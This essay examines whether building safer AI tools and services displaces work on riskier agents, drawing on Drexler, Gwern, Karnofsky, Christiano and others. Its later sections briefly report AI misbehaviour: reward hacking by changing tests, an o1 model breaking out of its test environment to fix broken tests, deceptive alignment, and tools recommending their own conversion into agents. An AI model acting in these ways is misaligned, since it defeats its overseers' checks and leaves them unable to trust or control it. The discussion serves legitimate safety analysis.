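# Whether building useful AI systems displaces the pursuit of more dangerous AI

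## What the substitution argument claims

The substitution argument is the claim that building safer, useful AI systems reduces the development of more dangerous ones. The reasoning is that people pay for AI to get help with some job, such as reading contracts or writing software. If a system with modest risks does the job well, fewer customers will pay for a riskier system and fewer investors will back one.

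Versions of the argument compare different pairs of systems. The safer system is often a kind of tool AI, which answers, predicts or assists under human direction and does not pursue goals on its own. The more dangerous one is usually an agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive work. In one well-known version, Eric Drexler proposes supplying advanced AI as many bounded services instead of a single agent.

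A substitute is a product whose success lowers demand for, or investment in, another product. For example, Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that innovation in file sharing seems to have slowed because streaming services are convenient and fairly cheap, whereas heavy prosecution had failed to eliminate it. A complement is a product whose success raises demand for, or investment in, another, as better batteries do for electric cars. Safer AI could be a substitute for dangerous AI, a complement to it, or both.

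### Differential technological development

The argument comes from a broader idea about steering technology. In a 2002 paper on existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Some people will evade a ban, and for some technologies a single violation is enough to defeat its purpose. But people can change how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the passage but finds it too dismissive of bans, comparing them to a lock, which is worth having even though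 it will not stop a determined burglar.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked the idea into a proposal for governments and research funders. Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg were the other authors, and the journal *Science and Public Policy* published a later version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). In their own summary of the preprint, the five separate the technologies that lower risk into three categories:

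- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's examples include permissive action links, the locks that began to guard nuclear weapons against misuse in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the danger from it. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer would do this.
- Substitute technologies achieve similar benefits with less risk. Some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread through wild animals on a live virus, for instance, and a delivery method without the virus could protect the animals more safely.

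Much AI safety research falls under safety technologies, since it tries to make powerful systems behave well. Sandberg takes the same approach to AI, arguing that people want it so much that the most plausible way to avoid the risk is to develop techniques for making it safe. The substitution argument instead depends on people being willing to settle for something else.

Sandbrink and colleagues say this kind of steering requires people to anticipate or identify what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They find only that both are "sometimes viable", and they offer the approach as one lens within a wider governance of innovation.

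Sandberg's chapter, which draws partly on the joint paper, describes when the requirements hold. Anticipation is easier if the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell from the gap in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions what a nuclear weapon would do before anyone had built one. Anticipation is also easier if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Without these conditions, even motivated experts fail to foresee important uses. Soviet military censors, for example, let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. A safer technology is easiest to speed up if few people have worked on it, it has an existing technical core to improve, and it responds to research funding. It must also act directly on the risk. Sandberg expects the approach to work less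 well for general-purpose technologies, which would include AI, because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad.

### Four premises

For AI, the argument rests on these premises:

1. The safer system meets the same demand as the more dangerous one.
2. Money, chips and researchers are limited, so more for one kind of system means less for another.
3. Work that nobody funds arrives later than it otherwise would.
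4. Nobody else takes up what a developer drops.

Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and if any of them fails outright there is no displacement.

Economists have some evidence on whether one AI model takes customers from another, although they studied rival language models rather than safer and riskier designs. Using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that some new releases mainly draw demand away from competing models while others mainly attract new users. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that no single model dominates across uses. It also estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a small price cut raises use by a slightly larger percentage and barely changes total spending. A safer model could therefore plausibly win the jobs it does well without changing demand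 for other models in the remaining jobs. These studies cannot settle how developers invest, because that depends on products developers hope to sell years from now.

Resources are scarce at any given moment, and a chip used to serve customers is not training a new model. Over several years, however, the supply grows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that their cost grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Budgets growing this fast have room for both safer and riskier work.

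Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that as long as research and development continue, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, displacement can only delay dangerous AI. The delay can still matter a great deal if people use it to develop protection, but it is worth little if they don't. Sandberg argues, for example, that vaccines would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World if they had come before long-range sea voyages.

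The premise that nobody else steps in looks weakest where there are many capable developers. Sandberg points to the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can cause a global consequence, and each judges the merits independently and fallibly, the chance that at least one goes ahead approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. If each laboratory has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two laboratories and 65 percent with ten. Rivalry may make this worse, since in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) participants who lagged behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The same logic also makes a safer project more likely to start, because it needs only one willing funder.

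### How displacement could work

The most direct channel is buyer demand. *Consumers' risk perception, market demand, and firm innovation*, a study with evidence from China, describes in general terms how people who perceive more risk will pay more for safety, and how firms may become less willing to innovate in technologies that look dangerous. Nielsen adds that markets reward safety when the danger to the customer is immediate and visible. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet aircraft, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer planes. Markets do badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure.

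Most of the harms that AI safety researchers fear are of this badly handled kind. A company that buys a risky agent bears only a small part of the risk that such agents escape human control. Buyers who choose the safer system will therefore mostly do so because it is cheaper or more reliable. If it costs more or does less, their fear of catastrophe may not be enough to make them choose it.

Displacement could also happen on the supply side, through competition for staff and chips. A laboratory that assigns its best engineers and most of its computing power to assistants has less of both for other work, regardless of what its customers think about risk. This kind of displacement can happen quickly and within a single company, but it is also the easiest to reverse, because engineers can leave for a rival.

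Lock-in, where a technology stays dominant because early adoption made alternatives costly to develop, is slower and harder to undo. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, describes how research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better, and argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try other ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to current AI. Chips that suit transformers, the architecture behind most language models, could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text, even if diffusion were better in the long run.

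Money and skills can lock in a technology too. The Google DeepMind paper argues that the current way of building AI has trained a workforce and attracted investments that a new approach could not use as efficiently. While the current approach keeps producing results, funders have little reason to back an unproven alternative that is riskier, takes longer to pay off and might strand the assets they already own. The paper also notes that if frontier computing keeps getting more expensive, the incentive to find a cheaper approach grows. On balance, it predicts that the current approach will keep the vast majority of research investment.

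Lock-in is a problem for the substitution argument because it protects whichever technology came first, whether or not it is safe. The people who describe lock-in generally don't see it as a safeguard either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats the dominance of language models, sustained partly by shared tools and benchmarks, as a harm that narrows the search for better ideas. Lock-in also favours one technology over another only if they differ in the relevant way. Specialised chips may disadvantage text diffusion, but they will run a transformer that answers questions and one that acts as an agent equally well.

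The remaining channel is political. Sandberg, reviewing past bans, finds that they tend to work when few people want the technology. He thinks bans on human reproductive cloning held simply because demand was very low. A safer system that provided most of what people hoped to get from dangerous AI would reduce demand for dangerous AI, since voters and officials who already had better medicines and higher productivity would have less to gain from taking the risk. Their reluctance could matter even without a ban. Nielsen thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or delayed certain nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop. These are only analogies, though, and years of harmless AI products might just as well persuade the public that the next system will be harmless too.

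### How a safer system can help a riskier one

A safer product can also make a dangerous one more likely. A company can spend the profits from a cautious product on a less cautious one, and the product can attract investment even before it makes a profit. According to a Google DeepMind paper, further growth in training would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and developers' willingness to spend that much will probably depend on whether intermediate models show that larger ones can produce significant economic value. A popular, well-behaved assistant is very good evidence of this. Investors who see it may conclude that more capable AI will be profitable, and fund the work that the assistant was meant to displace.

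Methods carry over as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve software, leading to more capable systems that then improve it further. A tool that only helps programmers could contribute to this loop without ever acting on its own. The paper adds that many capabilities are dual-use, such as finding weaknesses in software, which can help both attackers and defenders. Nielsen is among those who argue that even some work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

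Hardware is the most literal case of sharing. A company that builds data centres to serve a safe product can later use them to train a more dangerous one.

A safer system displaces a dangerous one most when it can do much the same things for customers, but systems that similar usually share models, chips and techniques, so work on the safer one can also help people build the dangerous one. A narrow program that predicts the outcome of one kind of chemical reaction would help someone trying to build AGI very little, but it would also take away very few of their customers.

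### Weighing the two effects

A small formula, which is this report's own and deliberately crude, shows how displacement and assistance balance. Suppose that developers add one unit of safer development, say a year's work by a team of a given size. Then

$$\text{change in risk} = r_s + (a - d) \times r_d$$

Here $r_s$ is the risk from one unit of safer development, and $r_d$ is the risk from one unit of dangerous development. The displacement rate, $d$, is how much dangerous development each added unit of safer development prevents. The last term, $a$, is how much dangerous development the safer system adds by acting as a complement. The risk $r_s$ is rarely zero, even for substitutes with a good reputation. *The low-carbon risk society* lists a dozen risk trade-offs each for solar energy, electric vehicles and efficiency retrofits.

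Suppose dangerous development is ten times as risky as safer development, so that $r_s = 1$ and $r_d = 10$. If $d = 0.3$ and $a = 0.1$, the change is 1 + (0.1 − 0.3) × 10 = −1, so overall risk falls by 1. If $a$ is 0.3 instead, the safer system adds as much dangerous work as it displaces. The second term is then zero, and risk rises by 1, which is the safer system's own contribution. The break-even point is where $d - a$ equals $r_s / r_d$, which is 0.1 here. To reduce overall risk, displacement therefore has to exceed assistance by more than enough to offset the risk of the safer system itself.

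The displacement rate, $d$, already accounts for dangerous work that rivals pick up. If a unit of safer work leads developers to drop half a unit of dangerous work, and competitors take over 40% of what was dropped, $d$ is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The formula leaves out time. If the dropped work resumes three years later, $d$ might be 0.3 over the first few years but close to zero over a decade. The formula also treats risk as adding up smoothly, but a single breakthrough in one laboratory could raise it suddenly.

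### Why people disagree about what is dangerous

The labels "safer" and "more dangerous" are probably the most contested part of the argument. For example, in his 2002 paper Bostrom named superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a technology especially worth promoting, arguing that it would help against other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify superintelligence that way.

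Nielsen gives five more examples of technologies that are hard to classify: the capacity to retaliate after a nuclear attack, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. A missile shield protects a country, but it also gives that country less to fear from retaliation, which may make it readier to strike first. In his experience, well-informed people often insist that the answer in a given case is obvious, but disagree about what it is.

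The disagreement about AI comes from different views of what makes it dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the reasoning of people who speak about AI risk into chains of claims. Ten of the pessimistic speakers reasoned that AI systems will become more capable, more agentic and able to improve or copy themselves, until people can no longer steer them. Nine reasoned that capabilities are advancing faster than safety measures, governance and public understanding can follow. Someone who worries only about losing control of agents can regard a question-answering system as safe, however popular it becomes, but someone who worries about speed may see a hugely successful one as among the more dangerous things a company could build, because its success would draw more money and talent into the field.

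With $d = 0.3$ and $a = 0.1$, a person who considers the dangerous system ten times as risky as the safer one calculates that risk falls by 1. A person who considers it only twice as risky calculates 1 + (0.1 − 0.3) × 2, a rise of 0.6. For that person, the argument would support the safer project only if $d$ exceeded $a$ by more than 0.5.

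## AI services instead of a single agent: Drexler's proposal and the tool AI debate

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. The institute's researchers assumed that AGI would be an agent with some overriding goal, and they wanted a theory of how to give it a good one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), objected that they had missed the safer option of building powerful AI as a tool.

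Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could do the same with AGI and never write the instruction to act.

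In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), written for the institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that explaining a plan is as harmless as it sounds. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the answer. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix automatically, because human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little.

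Another reply, more directly relevant to displacement, is that even if the tool works, somebody will build an agent anyway to gain power or get ahead of rival teams. Karnofsky had already heard this objection. He answered that a programmer that reckless would not apply the institute's theory of good goals either, and that the right remedy was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer to the institute, but it gives up the substitution argument, because such measures would be needed only if people still wanted to build agents when they had tools.

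### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that "comprehensive AI services" could do everything people hope to get from AGI, which would leave little practical reason to build an AGI agent.

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a system that performs a task for a client with limited resources and in limited time. His favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still end once it had turned one text into another, and long-term plans would not help it do that. Drexler argues that developers who optimise such a system for quality and efficiency will tend to remove any computation spent on anything else, including plans for world domination.

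AI research and development is itself a collection of tasks, such as interpreting what a client wants, proposing a design, building and testing it, monitoring its performance and upgrading it. If AI can eventually do all human tasks, it can do these as well, and by 2017 researchers had already automated a few of them, such as the search for better neural network architectures. As automation spreads, AI improves at an increasing rate, but this does not require any single system to rewrite itself. Developers can pool data from many copies of a product, train a new version at a central site, test it and release it. The version that customers use can stay fixed until the next release.

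No single service can do everything, but a collection of services is general if it includes a service that builds new ones, because it can then be extended to any task that comes up. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler's slides for a 2019 workshop, presents "comprehensive" in CAIS as the counterpart of "general" in AGI.

Drexler compares AI services with what he calls the classic AGI agent, a single system that contains both its abilities and the means to acquire more, and that modifies itself while pursuing goals in the world. He argues that customers value AI for what it does, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that services could do all of it. Building the agent would mean combining the same functions in one autonomous system, which is harder and would prevent developers from testing each component separately or having independent systems criticise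 one another's proposals. He concludes that the incentives to build such agents "appear to be remarkably small".

He applies the same reasoning to rivalry. In markets and on battlefields, the need for speed gives people a reason to hand tactical decisions to machines. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, so leaders have time to compare the options an AI system lays out and little reason to let it decide for them.

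### A forecast and a stronger claim

Drexler forecasts that AI services will reach superhuman ability before anyone builds an AGI agent. He also makes the stronger claim that these services will then remove most of the incentive to build one. The forecast could be right even if the stronger claim is wrong, just as sailing ships came before steamships without removing the incentive to build them.

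In Drexler's proposal, bounded AI services displace only unbounded agents, which modify themselves and choose their own tasks. The proposal still includes other agents. "In this picture agents are not central, they are products," he said in a talk with the same title as his report (Drexler, 2018, *Reframing Superintelligence*). He counts a self-driving car as both an agent, because it plans and acts, and a service.

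Even for that kind, Drexler does not expect complete displacement. He thinks curiosity and long-standing ambition will keep people working towards AGI, and that they will probably succeed "unless actively prevented". He also grants that services would make an AGI agent easier to build, since systems that can develop any kind of AI could be used to develop one. He therefore expects both displacement and assistance, the two terms in the previous section's formula. He hopes that by the time somebody builds such an agent, the rest of the world will have superhuman services for security and monitoring, and will be able to contain it.

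Drexler also presents the model partly as advice. If developers already build services, guidelines telling them to continue would require little change, and he thinks such guidelines could make a safe path more likely without slowing anyone down.

### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that any world that relies on tool AIs is unstable, because the people who build and use AI have reasons to prefer agents. Agents earn them more money and, less obviously, agency makes the systems more intelligent.

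Gwern's economic argument is that customers want results rather than advice. Drivers want to reach their destination, and investors want profits. A person who has to act on the advice slows things down, and after a while may not even improve the decision. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings. People who only supervise also lose the skill they would need to catch errors. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but argues that the economic pressure remains.

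The argument about intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it a tool. So the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

Gwern then explains why it should be better. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to do next, and there are choices to make at every level:

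- during a calculation, which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing;
- during training, which examples to learn from and how much to adjust after each one;
- when gathering data, which new examples to ask for;
- in design, what architecture and settings to use;
- in the world, which experiments to run.

A toy problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose a part fails above some unknown temperature, and an engineer wants to locate that temperature to within a thousandth of the possible range. The engineer would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures. If the engineer always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, each result halves that range, and ten tests are enough.

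A fixed dataset works poorly for some problems. A recording of random robot arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system could not learn to grip from it. A system that controls the arm can repeat movements that nearly worked. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained.

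Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably keeps testing variations to increase usage. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and Google Maps receives the results as new data. The whole system therefore acts on the world and adjusts to what happens, whether or not its designers intended it to.

The economic half of this seems to me the stronger, or at least the more relevant to displacement.

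Many of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside a laboratory and are not what makes an agent dangerous. Developers can let a program pick its next training example and still release the finished system as a fixed translator. This is the separation of development from product that Drexler describes. Learning by acting in the world is harder to fit into that scheme.

### A worked example: recommending trades or making them

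A program that looks for underpriced shares is a tool if it sends recommendations to a trader, who approves or rejects them, and an agent if it places the orders itself.

Suppose the program needs one second to find an opportunity and the trader needs one second to approve it. Even an infinitely fast program could then only double the pace, because the trader's second remains. Gwern uses high-frequency trading to make this point, which is an application of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. If the program takes $m$ seconds and the trader $h$, then

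$$\text{speed-up from removing the trader} = \frac{h + m}{m}$$

With $h = 1$, removing the trader makes the process twice as fast when $m = 1$ and 1,001 times as fast when $m = 0.001$. The firm therefore has more to gain from removing the trader as the program gets faster.

But the value of speed depends on how much is lost by waiting. Suppose each opportunity is worth \$100 when the program spots it and loses half its value every second. A trader who takes three seconds captures \$12.50. The agent captures almost the full \$100, but once in a thousand trades it makes a \$50,000 blunder that the trader would have caught. Those blunders average \$50 per trade, which leaves about \$50, so the firm does better without the trader. The tool becomes the better choice only if blunders happen more often than about once in 570 trades.

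If the opportunity takes a day instead of a second to lose half its value, the trader can spend a minute checking the recommendation and lose about five cents. The tool then earns \$99.95, while the agent still earns \$50.

The tool can compete with the agent where decisions are slow and whoever makes a mistake also pays for it. These are roughly the conditions in which Drexler expects people to keep control. The second condition is the worrying one, because if the \$50,000 loss falls on other people, the firm has no financial reason to count it, and the agent is the better choice for the firm at either speed.

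A tool can also recommend that it be replaced with an agent. *Tools want to become agents* is based on the observation that a good plan uses every available resource, including the AI system itself. This is a further problem for the firm in this example, because if a manager asks the program how to increase profits, the correct answer may be to let the program place the orders.

### Objections to the services model

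In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a summary of Drexler's report of the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted the forecast that services would come first but rejected the stronger claim. He agreed that systems assembled from separate parts tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. But in image recognition and language processing, a single network trained on the whole job, from input to output, had eventually beaten systems of parts that people had designed. Shah expected that a unified AGI agent would likewise outperform the services at most tasks once developers could build one.

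Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Book Review* (2019), liked its comparison with machines. A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. He was unsure that intelligence can be divided in the same way. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for instance, offers few past cases to train on, and people manage such tasks with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler's answer is that a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to produce than services, if the best way to train a general reasoner was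 to let it compete in simulated worlds. He expected eventual pressure to build agents if a service could only suggest how to make paperclips 10 percent more efficiently while an agent would invent something new, and he could not see why Drexler disagreed.

It is also unclear how long the world would have AI services without AGI. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would build an AGI out of services, or use services to design one, as soon as it became possible. If someone did, the world would have no quiet period in which to prepare its defences. Drexler's report says that AGI needs conceptual breakthroughs and services do not. Shah offered some support for this, noting that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and that nobody quite knew how to make them plan for the very long term. Dai doubted that this breakthrough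 would come later than the others that comprehensive services would need. If he is right, developing services first would give the world very little extra time to prepare for AGI.

### Barak's reply and Drexler's second look

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave Gwern a different answer, arguing that tools and agents specialise. He did not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he did not insist on a human in every loop. He argued that the most efficient known way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to make predictions about a fixed body of data. Reinforcement learning can then turn the model into an agent, but in his view most of the agent's intelligence comes from the predictive model. Barak also did not think that a world restricted to tools would be as rich as one with agents, and researchers at RAND have since tried to model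 the cost of such a restriction.

Barak's account fits the history of language models well. GPT-3 and GPT-4 acquired a wide range of abilities mostly by predicting text, with little of the active choosing that one would expect from Gwern's argument. Gwern's partial answer is that the text was written by people, who are agents, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents. Either way, building specialised tools does not replace building agents, because if an agent's intelligence comes from the predictive model inside it, every improvement to that model as a tool also improves the agent.

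Drexler returned to his report in 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. He thought the report's abstract model had held up quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, but one technology could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He was reassured by how easily developers could adapt a general model to a narrow role.

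Drexler conceded other points. In 2019 he had argued that packing every function into a single system would be needlessly complicated. He said language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, by showing that one system could hold a broad range of functions. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would develop them, even though services had reduced their value. He also found it far from reassuring that a language model could play the role of a dangerous agent if prompted to. But he still knew of no persuasive case that a powerful unified agent would be worth more than a well-organised set of services, and he attributed the continued interest in building one to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

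### How the predictions compare with the products of 2025 and 2026

The main AI products of 2025 and 2026 are general models that companies sell as services, by subscription or metered access. Developers test each release and later replace it with another. This is close to Drexler's forecast, except that the services come from a few general models instead of many specialised ones. Shah, who expected end-to-end training to succeed, was more accurate on that point.

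The same models also work as agents. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and OpenAI released Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that making AI agentic is good business because users want it. They add that developers cannot keep a model tool-like merely by wanting to, since training for effectiveness tends to produce initiative as well. They cite o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

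Gwern's economic forecast has therefore held up well. The forecast about intelligence was less accurate about timing, because AI systems first gained broad abilities from passive prediction. Since late 2024, however, developers have added much more reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and the use of software tools, which is the direction Gwern expected.

Whether Drexler's stronger claim has failed depends on how one classifies the new products. A coding agent that works on one assignment for an hour and then stops is a service by his definition and an agent by Gwern's. Nobody sells the self-modifying agent with open-ended goals that Drexler thought would have so little value. But leading companies still say they are aiming for AGI or superintelligence, and they keep giving their agents longer assignments and wider permissions. An agent with a month-long assignment, a budget and access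 to a company's systems would still be nominally bounded, but those bounds would offer much less protection than a translation system's do.

Assistants met the demand for answers, and customers then asked for systems that would do the work. Nothing in this record suggests that assistants reduced investment in agents, and they clearly helped developers build them. They helped because, by Karnofsky's own description, a tool and an agent share the hard step of working out what to do, and differ only in whether the program reports the result or acts on it. That separation makes a tool easy to specify, but it also makes the tool easy to convert into an agent.

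Language model assistants may have displaced work on agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning in games and simulations, which made up much of the most ambitious work on agents before language models. An agent built on a model of human text could be safer than a more capable successor to those systems, and Paul Christiano's case for language model agents rests on this comparison.

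## Language model agents as a safer route than reinforcement learning

Programmers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step with ordinary software such as a web browser, and returns the result to the model as text. AutoGPT, a free program that became popular in spring 2023, did little more than repeat this loop. Models choose better steps if they first write out their reasoning. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and anyone supervising the agent can read it.

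Reinforcement learning produces an agent by having a system attempt a task many times. A program scores each outcome, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to specify or understand the steps. AlphaGo used this method to improve on the human games in its database. But training also strengthens any trick that raises the score. A system rewarded when a piece of code passes its tests can learn to fix the code or to change the tests. Changing the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means obtaining the reward without doing the task as intended.

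An agent like AutoGPT mostly imitates steps that people would take, and describes them in ordinary words. Training end to end, which adjusts the whole system according to the final outcome, does not guarantee that a system will do either. People who hope that language model agents will displace agents trained end to end are relying on this difference.

### From games to language models

In 2018, reinforcement learning seemed more promising than language models to the laboratories trying to build AGI. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and was working on AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI was training a team of agents, OpenAI Five, to play the battle game Dota 2. The agents beat the world champions in April 2019, after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. OpenAI's first GPT language model, released in June 2018, was a far smaller project.

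Within five years the priorities had reversed. In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the company had closed the robotics team he led, which had used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. He explained that work went much faster in fields with plenty of data, and robotics had too little. Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the field's early focus on games had been a misstep. His own project had tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but they found rewards so rarely that they learned very little despite using a great deal of computing power. He thought researchers had to build the language model first.

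Many of the people who had built reinforcement learning agents later worked on language models. Jakub Pachocki, who had led OpenAI Five, later led the development of GPT-4. At DeepMind, Oriol Vinyals had led AlphaStar, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had co-written the 2013 paper on agents that learned to play Atari games. Both appear in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, the transcript of a conversation with the four leaders of Google's main language model project. DeepMind changed course later than OpenAI. It published Gopher, its first very large language model, in December 2021. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined organisation released Gemini that December.

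Language models therefore displaced most of the leading laboratories' work on game-playing agents. They did so by drawing away staff and computing power, and the reasons Zaremba and Karpathy gave for the shift were technical. Customer demand surely reinforced the shift later, but it cannot have started it, because OpenAI sold no access to a language model until 2020 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Some work on game-playing agents continued. In 2022, for instance, DeepMind treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game and used reinforcement learning to play it.

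Karpathy's account also implies that the displacement would not last, because if the agents failed for lack of a language model, researchers who built one had supplied what was missing.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who had led a team on language model safety at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, argued for language model agents in July 2023. The centre's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, was testing what such agents could do. Some people worried that publishing the results would help others build better agents. Christiano thought sharing them would do perhaps five to ten times as much good as harm, though he called this a wild guess. He reasoned partly that faster progress on these agents might do no harm.

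He thought language model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In his view, the fear that AI systems will seize control from people comes mainly from scaling up optimisation that nobody can inspect. A language model agent divides its work into tasks that people understand and passes the results along in a form people can read. This makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and gives developers more places to intervene.

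A program like AutoGPT pursues its goal by taking steps that a person would rate highly, given their understanding of the goal. The model therefore predicts human judgement at every step, and Christiano thought even the models of 2023 would avoid sub-plans that people would find unacceptable. Developers don't have to turn the goal into a measurable score, which is the step where reward hacking begins. Christiano wrote that such agents now looked able to reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared.

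Christiano's other safety argument was that developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model if the scaffold contributes more of that ability. He expected weaker models to be less prone to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other aim. He therefore thought the world would be safer, at any fixed level of ability, if more of that ability came from agents and less from larger models.

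### The overhang

Christiano's "overhang" argument for working on agents early would apply even if agents were not safe. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents would accumulate unused. Once the incentives grew, people would make all of those improvements in a rush, when the models were more powerful. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements and slow progress later.

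He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would give back half a day later on. A day when AI systems are very powerful is probably worth about twice as much for reducing risk as a day in 2023, because researchers will have more relevant systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. If $c$ is the number of days returned and $v$ is the value of a later day compared with a present one, then

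$$\text{net gain in useful time} = c \times v - 1$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the result is zero, so the trade roughly breaks even. The result is sensitive to both guesses. Christiano was sympathetic to values of $c$ anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which, with $v$ still at 2, give results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He also thought that $v$ might be well above 2. With $v = 4$ and the central guess of $c = 0.5$, the result is a gain of one day.

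The value of $c$ depends on how neglected an area is. Speeding up every part of AI by a day brings everything forward by a day, so Christiano reasoned that $c$ must average zero across all kinds of progress. It is positive where investment is low and can easily expand, and negative where investment is already high. Agents fit the first case in 2023, but every leading developer now sells them, so the same calculation would not justify speeding them up today.

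Christiano was unsure of the net effect, because better agents would attract more investment into AI generally and leave less time to prepare. He tentatively guessed that improving them was positive overall, but he strongly discouraged people from choosing this work as a safety strategy, since companies were already looking for the same improvements and one more person would make little difference.

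### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Christiano was describing a kind of agent that developers were unlikely to keep building. He said that AutoGPT did not work and that he knew of hardly any task on which splitting the problem among several model calls beat a single well-written prompt. When he used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, it produced whole solutions at once, faster than he could type them, and did not seem to work through human-like steps.

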